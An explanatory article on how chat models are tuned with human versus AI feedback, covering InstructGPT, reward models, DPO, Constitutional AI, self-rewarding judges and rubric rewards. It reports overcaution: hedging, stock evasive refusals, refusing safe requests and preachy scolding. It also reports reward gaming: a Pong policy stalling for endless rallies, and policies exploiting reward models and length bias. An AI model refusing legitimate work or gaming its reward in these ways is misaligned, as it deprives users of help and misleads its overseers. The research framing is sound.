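# Human feedback and AI feedback in training chat models

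## How does feedback turn a text predictor into a chat model?

A chat model is a language model that answers questions and follows instructions in conversation. Developers make one in two broad phases. They first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. This produces a base model, which they then tune until its continuations take the form of useful answers. Much of this tuning uses comparisons. A rater looks at two answers to the same prompt and records which is better, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer raters prefer. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the raters are people, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when another language model does the rating. Reinforcement learning means training a system by scoring what it does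 rather than by giving it examples to copy.

A single prompt can show the effect of tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares a base model and a tuned model on the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush, but only the tuned model's reply reads as an answer. The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, an online gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. The tuned model, Tülu 3 405B from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

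### From example answers to comparisons

Tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good answer, and continue the next-token training on those pairs. This training lowers −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the example answer y given the prompt x. SFT teaches the model the question-and-answer format, and even a fairly small number of examples has a large effect.

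The weakness of training on example answers is that somebody has to write them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that good examples are slow and expensive to produce, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two finished answers than to write an ideal one. Lambert points out that a comparison, unlike an example, also marks one answer as the kind to avoid, and that it applies to the answer as a whole rather than to each token in turn.

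Training from comparisons is older than chat models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it for Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. They fitted a reward function, itself a neural network, to these choices while training a policy to maximise it. (A policy maps situations to choices of action. For a chat model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.) With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip.

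The same experiments revealed a problem that the method still has. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the fitted reward captured only part of the goal, and the policy learned to earn high reward without achieving the rest. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to text, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make its story continuations more cheerful or more descriptive. Summarising went less well, and after 60,000 labels the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these copies even to summaries that people had written. The researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test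 of accuracy.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, with labels collected in large batches and much closer contact with the labellers. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model using about 65,000 comparisons, and its summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

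### InstructGPT

The version that became standard for chat models came from OpenAI in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test. The training had three steps:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 trained on them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and the rest from customers of OpenAI's programming interface.
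2. **Reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise preference labels, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team then trained a separate network, the reward model, to give any answer a single number that predicts these rankings.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** On about 31,000 further prompts the tuned model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. No person labelled anything at this step.

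Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. Contractors who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not just learned the preferences of the people who trained it. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should have used only information from a given text. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it described the method as the same as InstructGPT's, with slight changes in data collection.

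InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, for instance declining to predict what a fast cannonball would do to a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the cause was their own instructions, which told contractors to reward epistemic humility. If they are right, the reward model learned to score hedged answers higher, and reinforcement learning then trained InstructGPT to produce them.

### From a comparison to a score

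The reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that a rater picks A about 69 times in 100. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, because only differences between rewards matter. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players.

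Training uses the same formula to infer rewards from recorded comparisons. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). With the rewards above, the loss is 0.37 if the rater picked A and 1.17 if the rater picked B, so a surprising label changes the scores more. Over many labels, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities match the recorded frequencies. The reward difference between two answers is therefore the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other, so odds of 69 to 31 correspond to a difference of 0.8.

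This formula is a strong simplification because it treats different kinds of disagreement alike. A difference of 0.8 might mean that every rater slightly prefers A but sometimes chooses B, or that two-thirds of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Researchers also don't usually measure the 69% directly. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a judgment from only one contractor, so the reward model estimated frequencies by pooling similar cases. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

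### From a score to a policy

Training the policy only to maximise the reward fails, because the reward model is an estimate of human preferences and is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues measured this failure by training summarisers with progressively weaker constraints on optimisation. Labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries, but that further optimisation made them worse, even as the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

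Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for each prompt x as

maximise E(r(x, y)) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the base policy, the model this stage starts from (usually the SFT model). E(r(x, y)) is the average reward of the answers y that π produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over those same answers, and it grows as π moves away from π₀. β sets the optimisation strength. Many papers put β on the penalty instead, so their β is the inverse of this one and a large value keeps π closer to π₀.

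The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(β × reward). It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities again add up to one.

Suppose the starting model produces answer A from the earlier example 30% of the time and answer B 70% of the time. At β = 0 these shares stay the same. The share of A rises to 49% at β = 1, 83% at β = 3 and 96% at β = 5. The reward model predicts that a rater would pick A only about two times in three, but at β = 5 the policy produces A almost every time. Strong optimisation pushes the policy towards whichever answer has the higher score, rather than reproducing the spread of raters' opinions.

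The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If A's probability had started at one in a thousand, β = 1 would raise it only to about two in a thousand. This fits Lambert's view that light tuning mostly brings out what the base model can already do, though he doubts this holds for models trained with very large amounts of reinforcement learning.

Nobody can evaluate the formula directly for a real chat model, because Z(x) sums over every possible text. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to approximate the solution by trial and error. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the penalty is subtracted from the score. A small, bounded update then makes the tokens of well-scored answers more likely. The approximation can be loose. In a test where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the ideal policy, a clear gap remained after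 two million training samples, though longer training largely closed it. A developer can also use the reward model without further training, by sampling several answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers then has much the same effect as raising β.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution for the ideal policy to express the reward in terms of that policy: r(x, y) equals (1/β) × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), plus a term that contains Z(x) and depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. This leaves a loss on the policy itself, −log σ(m/β), where m is the log of π/π₀ for the winning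 answer minus the log of π/π₀ for the losing one. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO still needs a frozen copy of the starting model to supply π₀, but it needs no reward model and no sampling during training, which made preference training much simpler to run. Lambert dates its wide adoption in open models to late 2023, after developers had found that it needed a lower learning rate.

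### What changes when the rater changes

These formulas are the same whether the rater is a person or a model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses one set of equations for both RLHF, where humans are the annotators, and RLAIF, where strong language models are. Given the same prompts and candidate answers, the two methods differ only in the probability p that the rater records A as better than B.

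Putting the Bradley–Terry formula into the exact solution shows what that quantity does. If the reward model fits the labels perfectly, then

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × (p / (1 − p))^β.

With the same starting shares of 30% and 70% and β set to 1, human raters who pick A 69% of the time raise its share to 49%, as before. A judge model (a language model in the role of rater) that picks A 90% of the time raises it to 79%, while one that picks A only 40% of the time lowers it to 22%. A judge can favour a different option from people, or favour the same option more or less strongly, and either difference affects the trained model. Raising β widens both differences. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create it, so the bias must come from the feedback.

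The equations sometimes contain assumptions about the rater. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes even when the choice is obvious. The right correction may differ for a judge model. Some forms of RLAIF use the judge's score directly as the reward, without fitting a reward model to its labels.

Researchers used substitutes for human raters before the term RLAIF existed. In many of the 2017 experiments, the rater was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On most of the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. Human labels did better on one task, a four-legged walker, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that stayed upright. Ziegler and colleagues replaced human judgments with a classifier trained to tell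 positive product reviews from negative ones. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases. Neither substitute resembles a modern judge model, but the results suggest that a rater's value depends on how well its preferences match the goal, and that human raters are not always better.

### Where else people come in

Developers choose between people and models at several steps, including preference labeling. The table compares InstructGPT with the AI-feedback experiments of Sharma and colleagues, who trained with DPO.

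| Decision | InstructGPT | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Customers and contractors | ShareGPT, a public dataset |
| Example answers | Contractors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude |
| Criteria for raters | Researchers' written instructions | A prompt template for the judge |
| Preference labels | Contractors | GPT-4 or Claude |
| Evaluation | Mainly contractors | The same model that gave the labels |

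Combining human and AI feedback is common. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, people write the principles and a model applies them. Even when people provide all the labels, the labels reflect more than those people's own views. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The contractors put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

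The other rows can matter as much as the labels. Sharma and colleagues found that training a model to imitate GPT-4's answers worked as well as, or better than, training it to imitate answers from the weaker GPT-3.5 and then training it on GPT-4's preferences. If a comparison of human and AI feedback also uses different example answers, those answers may cause differences that seem to come from the rater.

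Some tasks do not need a rater because correctness can be checked automatically, for example by running unit tests on a program or comparing an answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. The score from such a check is called a verifiable reward, and it replaces the learned reward in the objective above. If training then favours wrong answers, the cause is probably a badly specified check rather than anyone's preferences.

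## How does a language model act as the rater?

A language model can rate answers the same way it does other tasks, by predicting text. A developer writes a prompt containing a conversation, two candidate answers and an instruction for choosing between them, and the judge model's next token gives the choice. The rest of the training can stay the same as in InstructGPT. The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, which Lambert calls the earliest documented large-scale use of model-written data in RLHF.

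### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Their previous assistant had learned from human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it often met sensitive questions with a stock refusal because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. The researchers also wanted training goals that people could read. Nobody can summarise what tens of thousands of preference labels add up to, so they wrote the goals as a short list of principles, which they called a constitution.

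The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it red-team prompts, which are messages meant to bait a model into a harmful answer. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these, and a language model generated another 140,335. One prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked the model to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it wrote that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advised against the hacking.

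Each principle at this stage was a pair of requests, one for a critique and one for a revision. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each of the four rounds per prompt. They then fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers from all the rounds. To keep the model useful, they mixed in the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models did about as well when asked directly for a revision without a critique, but Bai and colleagues kept the critique partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

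To create preference labels, the researchers then had the fine-tuned model write two answers to each red-team prompt. A separate judge, usually a base model, received the conversation, the answers marked (A) and (B), a few solved examples and one of 16 principles for choosing between them. One principle favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers took the probabilities the judge assigned to A and B, scaled them to add up to one, and used the result as the label. If A's scaled probability was 0.7, the label was 0.7 rather than a plain win for A. These soft labels worked much better than recording only the winner.

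The model supplied all 182,831 harmlessness labels, and people supplied all 135,296 helpfulness labels. The researchers built the first RLAIF model by training a single reward model on both sets of labels and running reinforcement learning against it, as in RLHF.

In a variant, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The reasoning usually led to a clear choice, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting every label to between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a reward difference of about 4.6 between two answers, while a label of 0.6 corresponds to a difference of 0.4.

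Crowdworkers then compared the trained models in open-ended conversations. They judged the constitutional models significantly more harmless than the models trained only on human feedback, and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. The constitutional models were also almost never evasive, but when trained for too long, they scolded users or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reworded some principles to discourage preachy answers, which seemed to help.

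The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rater, because the human-feedback model was trained on one standard and tested on another. The crowdworkers who judged the final models were told to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The workers who produced the older human labels had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably rewarded evasion. The experiment does show that a written list of principles and a judge model can replace human harm labels and still produce a model that people rate as less harmful.

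### Reading a preference from two tokens

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two kinds of rater more directly. They took existing pairs of answers that people had labelled and had Google's PaLM 2 label the same pairs again. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Their labelling procedure has four steps:

1. **Set the task.** The prompt opens with a preamble that explains what to judge. It can also include a few solved examples.
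2. **Show the candidates.** The source text or conversation follows, with the two answers numbered 1 and 2.
3. **Ask for reasoning.** For summaries, the prompt asks the judge to consider coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and to explain which summary is better.
4. **Read the preference.** The researchers append this explanation to the original prompt, add an ending such as "Preferred Response=", and record the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token.

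Suppose the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.56 and "2" a probability of 0.24, with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing each by their sum of 0.80 gives preferences of 0.70 and 0.30.

A judge's ratings can depend on the order of the answers in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues ran every comparison twice, once in each order. If answer A gets 0.70 in one order and 0.50 in the other, its soft label is the average, 0.60. A judge that always gave 0.90 to the first answer would give A 0.90 and then 0.10. The average would be 0.50, which would train the reward model only to score the two answers equally.

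The reward model trains on the soft label with a small change to the loss. With d standing for r(A) − r(B), the loss for a label of 0.60 is

−0.6 × log σ(d) − 0.4 × log σ(−d).

This loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.60, a reward difference of about 0.41. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. The soft label gives the rater's probability p of preferring A for every pair, whereas InstructGPT usually had only one person's choice. But p is a token probability, and it matches the share of human raters who prefer A only if the judge is well calibrated. Bai and colleagues found that their judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on a set of test comparisons.

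The wording of the prompt changed the labels. Labeller agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and a human rater choose the same answer. On summaries, agreement rose from 76.1% to 78.0% when the prompt had a detailed preamble and the judge wrote out its reasoning. Adding eight solved examples to the detailed preamble cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%, but on harmless dialogue, adding two examples to the basic preamble raised it from 69.4% to 72.1%. Sampling several explanations and averaging the preferences reduced agreement. No single prompt was best for all three tasks, so a developer needs some human labels to choose one.

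Reading token probabilities is now less common. Lambert notes that current judges more often explain their reasoning and then state a choice in words.

### Scoring an answer directly

In the usual form of RLAIF, the reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the policy, its new answers look less like the earlier ones, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". Developers can collect new labels and train another reward model at intervals, but that takes time.

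Their alternative, direct RLAIF or d-RLAIF, has the judge score each answer during reinforcement learning. The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, where 1 means awful and 10 means perfect. The researchers take the probability of each possible score, scale the ten probabilities to add up to one, and calculate the average:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8. The average is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. The last step rescales this average to a range from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, the formula is (s − 5.5) / 4.5 and the reward is about 0.36. If another answer gets 0.3 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.2 on 8, its average is 6.9 and its reward is about 0.31. The most likely score is 7 in both cases, so recording only that score would hide the difference.

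Direct scoring avoids staleness because the judge relies on general abilities rather than on training with the early policy's answers. The policy can still learn to exploit whatever the judge overrates, and the judge must run for every answer it scores during training. In the usual method, the judge labels the data once to train a reward model, so a developer can use a larger judge. Lee and colleagues used their smallest PaLM 2 model for direct scoring to save computation, but people still preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy whose reward model had learned from a judge of the same size.

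### A model that rates its own answers

For helpful dialogue, the judge in d-RLAIF was the same model that the policy started from, and it stayed fixed while the policy improved. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues tried updating the judge and the policy together, using Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023.

The researchers first fine-tuned the base model on 3,200 human-written example answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. In each round that followed, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Under the scoring prompt, an answer could earn up to five points, one each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question, usefulness, clear organisation, and expert quality. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores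 were equal. DPO training on these pairs produced the next model, which wrote and scored the answers for the following round. The first round of preference training used 3,964 pairs, and the second used 6,942.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model's win rate rose from 9.9% before the two rounds to 15.4% after the first and 20.4% after the second. The model also became slightly better at judging, although the new training pairs contained no examples of it. The share of answer pairs it ranked in the same order as people rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The researchers think this happened because the model had become better at following instructions in general.

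The average answer more than doubled in length over the same rounds. Judges tend to rate longer answers higher, so length may account for part of the rise. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favoured the later models. However, the researchers ran only two rounds of preference training and saw little gain in mathematics or logical reasoning.

Later work addressed some of these limits. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that gains from such methods level off quickly because the methods focus on improving the model's answers rather than its judgments. It adds a step in which the model rates its own judgments and trains on the result. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.9% to 39.4%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) targets the weakness in mathematics by having the model compare individual steps of a solution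 rather than whole answers.

### Rubrics as rewards

Yuan and colleagues applied the same five criteria to every prompt, but developers now often write a separate rubric for each training prompt. A rubric is a list of criteria for one task or prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how rubrics moved from evaluation into training as developers looked for something like a verifiable reward for open-ended tasks. For example, a judge model can check whether medical advice names a safe dose, even though no program can check whether the advice is good.

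Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at Scale AI on questions in medicine and science. For each question, a strong OpenAI model received a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with about 7.5 criteria on average. It marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A smaller judge, GPT-4o mini, then decided whether an answer met each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

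r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. With a single criterion that a program can check, this becomes an ordinary verifiable reward.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The table applies the rubric to an imagined answer that calculates 780 mEq correctly and then recommends the whole dose.

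| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Notes that the base deficit calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | No |
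| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

The answer scores 1.7 out of a possible 5.3, which gives a reward of 0.32. An answer that missed only the optional criterion would get a reward of 0.94. A dangerous answer still gets a positive reward, but this matters less than it seems because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt. It makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of its group (Song, 2026, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*). Gunjal and colleagues used groups of 16 answers.

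They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. This worked better than the weighted sum, though it is harder to see why an answer got its score. The next experiment used overall scores. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics by physicians, and evaluated it on 1,000 others:

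| What the judge saw during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone or a reference answer alone added about eight points, and a rubric made from a reference answer added twelve. The model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' rubrics only when the model writing them had a good answer to work from. Removing the category labels from the rubrics did not lower the score, so the weights mattered less than one would expect from the formula.

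HealthBench scores answers by rubric, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluations, so these tests may favour rubric methods. The best rubric method also beat plain 1-to-10 scoring by a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that does not have this problem.

Rubrics also work for ordinary chat instructions, such as a request for a fixed length, tone and format. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), He, Li and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with rubric rewards and raised its score on their instruction-following test by 6.7 percentage points. They added extra criteria to stop the policy from exploiting the rubric. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) pairs 130,000 instructions with model-written checklists and attaches a checking program to any item that code can verify.

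Longer training does not always help. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on prompts that each had about seven expert-written criteria. The model's average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then fell.

### Where human judgment remains

AI feedback reduces the number of human judgments, but each remaining one affects many more labels. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way. They used 16 principles for choosing between answers, and each guided more than 11,000 comparisons on average. One is that the judge should prefer the answer that sounds most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. The researchers recommend that a wider group of people rework such principles before anyone relies on them.

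People can write rubrics, as 262 physicians did for HealthBench, or have models draft them. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model each draft a rubric and a third model merges the two. Someone still has to tell the drafting model which qualities to assess. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instructs the model to write five to ten weighted criteria for each chat prompt and suggests covering qualities such as factual correctness, tone, empathy and safety.

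Small changes to a judge's prompt can greatly affect how often the model agrees with people. Yuan and colleagues compared their additive scoring prompt with another five-point prompt that described each score as a level of quality. The same model agreed with people's ranking of 65.1% of answer pairs when given the additive prompt, but only 26.6% when given the other.

Human judgments also influence the judge through its training. Bai and colleagues used a model already trained on human helpfulness labels when they had their judge reason in writing. An off-the-shelf judge worked less well for He and colleagues, so they fine-tuned theirs on human evaluations. Yuan and colleagues built their 1,630 evaluation examples by keeping only model-written scores that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Training on those examples raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1%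 to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-rewarding that followed added three percentage points in total.

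## Does AI feedback train as good a chat model as human feedback?

A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same prompts and pairs of answers, changing only whether people or an AI labeled the pairs. People would then judge the two trained models without knowing which was which. Few experiments come close to this. The best known is still by Lee and colleagues, released in 2023 and published in 2024, and it used models that are now several generations old.

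### The same answers with different labels

All the trained models in that study started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2 Large. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on the judge's labels for the same pairs, then used each to train a policy with the same reinforcement learning method. Both policies started from the same supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which was also the baseline. Three human evaluators ranked the competing answers for each item, without ties.

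| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF in this table is statistically significant. RLAIF did clearly better on harmless dialogue, where evaluators judged 88% of its answers harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. They marked each answer as harmful or harmless instead of ranking the answers because many were equally safe.

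A language model helped select the human-feedback policy too, so the two arms were not completely separate. To choose which version of each policy to keep, the researchers used the model to compare several candidates with the SFT model, and also read a dozen examples themselves.

Length accounts for part of the gain over SFT. The summaries averaged 164 characters for RLAIF, 161 for RLHF and 132 for SFT, and people tend to prefer longer ones. Lee and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate win rates at equal length. RLAIF's win rate over SFT on summaries fell from 71% to 59%, and RLHF's from 73% to 61%, which removed more than half of each policy's margin above 50%. The adjustment hardly changed the results for helpful dialogue, where both policies had a 61% win rate over SFT. RLAIF and RLHF were still about equal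 after the adjustment, with RLAIF's win rate over RLHF at 47% on summaries and 50% on dialogue.

The same problem appears in *PRISM-X* (2026), where models tuned on preferences wrote first replies 71 characters longer than untuned models did, and length predicted which replies people preferred. A win rate over an untuned model is hard to interpret without correcting for length.

Adjusting for length widened RLAIF's lead on harmlessness to 91% against 78%, so length does not explain the result. A more likely explanation is a mismatch like the one in the Constitutional AI experiments. Lee and colleagues took their human labels from an earlier Anthropic project but recruited their own evaluators, who may have had a different idea of harm than the labelers.

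OpenAI researchers also found an advantage for AI feedback on safety. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had a language model check answers against detailed rules, such as that a refusal should include a short apology and not judge the user. They added the resulting score to that of an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. On an F1 score that combines safety with usefulness, their model scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a human-feedback baseline and 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful. The human-feedback model scored lower because it refused too many safe requests. Mu and colleagues warn that annotators rely on their own biases when instructions are vague, so AI feedback's advantage on safety may come as much from precise instructions as from the kind of rater.

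A large judge does not seem to be essential. When Lee and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 Large with a judge the same size as the policy, people preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time, a drop from 71% with the larger judge that was not statistically significant. Direct scoring, in which the small judge rates each answer during training, did at least as well. People preferred its answers to the SFT model's 74% of the time for summaries and 66% for helpful dialogue. When people compared summaries from the two small-judge methods, they chose those from direct scoring 60% of the time, or 56% after the adjustment for length.

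### Why equal agreement can hide different errors

Researchers often check a judge model by measuring how often it agrees with human labellers. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels 78.0% of the time, the next size down 73.8%, and Extra-Small 62.7%. People labelling the same dataset agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. The large judge therefore seems as good as another person, but the comparison probably overstates its ability, because Lee and colleagues tested the judges only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which are likely to be easier.

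A bigger problem is that the agreement rate measures how often a rater errs, but not on which pairs. Suppose most people prefer one answer in every pair. One rater picks that answer 75% of the time, whatever the pair. Another picks it 95% of the time on three-quarters of the pairs but only 15% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the worse answer in those pairs is longer and sounds more confident. Both raters agree with the majority 75% of the time.

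We can now train a policy for each rater, with β set to 3 and a reward model that fits that rater's labels perfectly. Each policy starts out giving the two answers equally often. By the formula in the first section, the first rater's labels raise the better answer's share to 96% on every pair. The second rater's labels raise it to almost 100% on most pairs and cut it to less than 1% on the others. With enough labels, random mistakes mostly average out, but the policy learns to repeat consistent mistakes.

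*AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested how well language models can stand in for human raters in research. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, and another human rater did so 66% of the time. But GPT-4's labels were far more consistent, with an average disagreement of 0.10 with the majority of its own repeated labels, compared with 0.35 across people.

The difference affected training. When the researchers optimised harder against a reward model built from human labels, human approval rose and then fell. When GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the final evaluation, its approval did not fall. A developer who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that much longer optimisation was safe. The researchers suspect that variability in the human labels weakened the reward model. When they added random noise to simulated labels, the same rise and fall appeared.

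In *AlpacaFarm*, people also compared the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The SFT model won 44% of the time, a model trained with PPO on GPT-4's labels 50%, and one trained with PPO on human labels 55%. AI feedback thus produced only about half the improvement that human feedback did, a worse result than in Lee and colleagues' study. One reason may be that the human labels came from the same pool of 16 crowdworkers who judged the final models, which favors the model trained on those labels. The researchers had selected these workers for agreeing with their own judgments.

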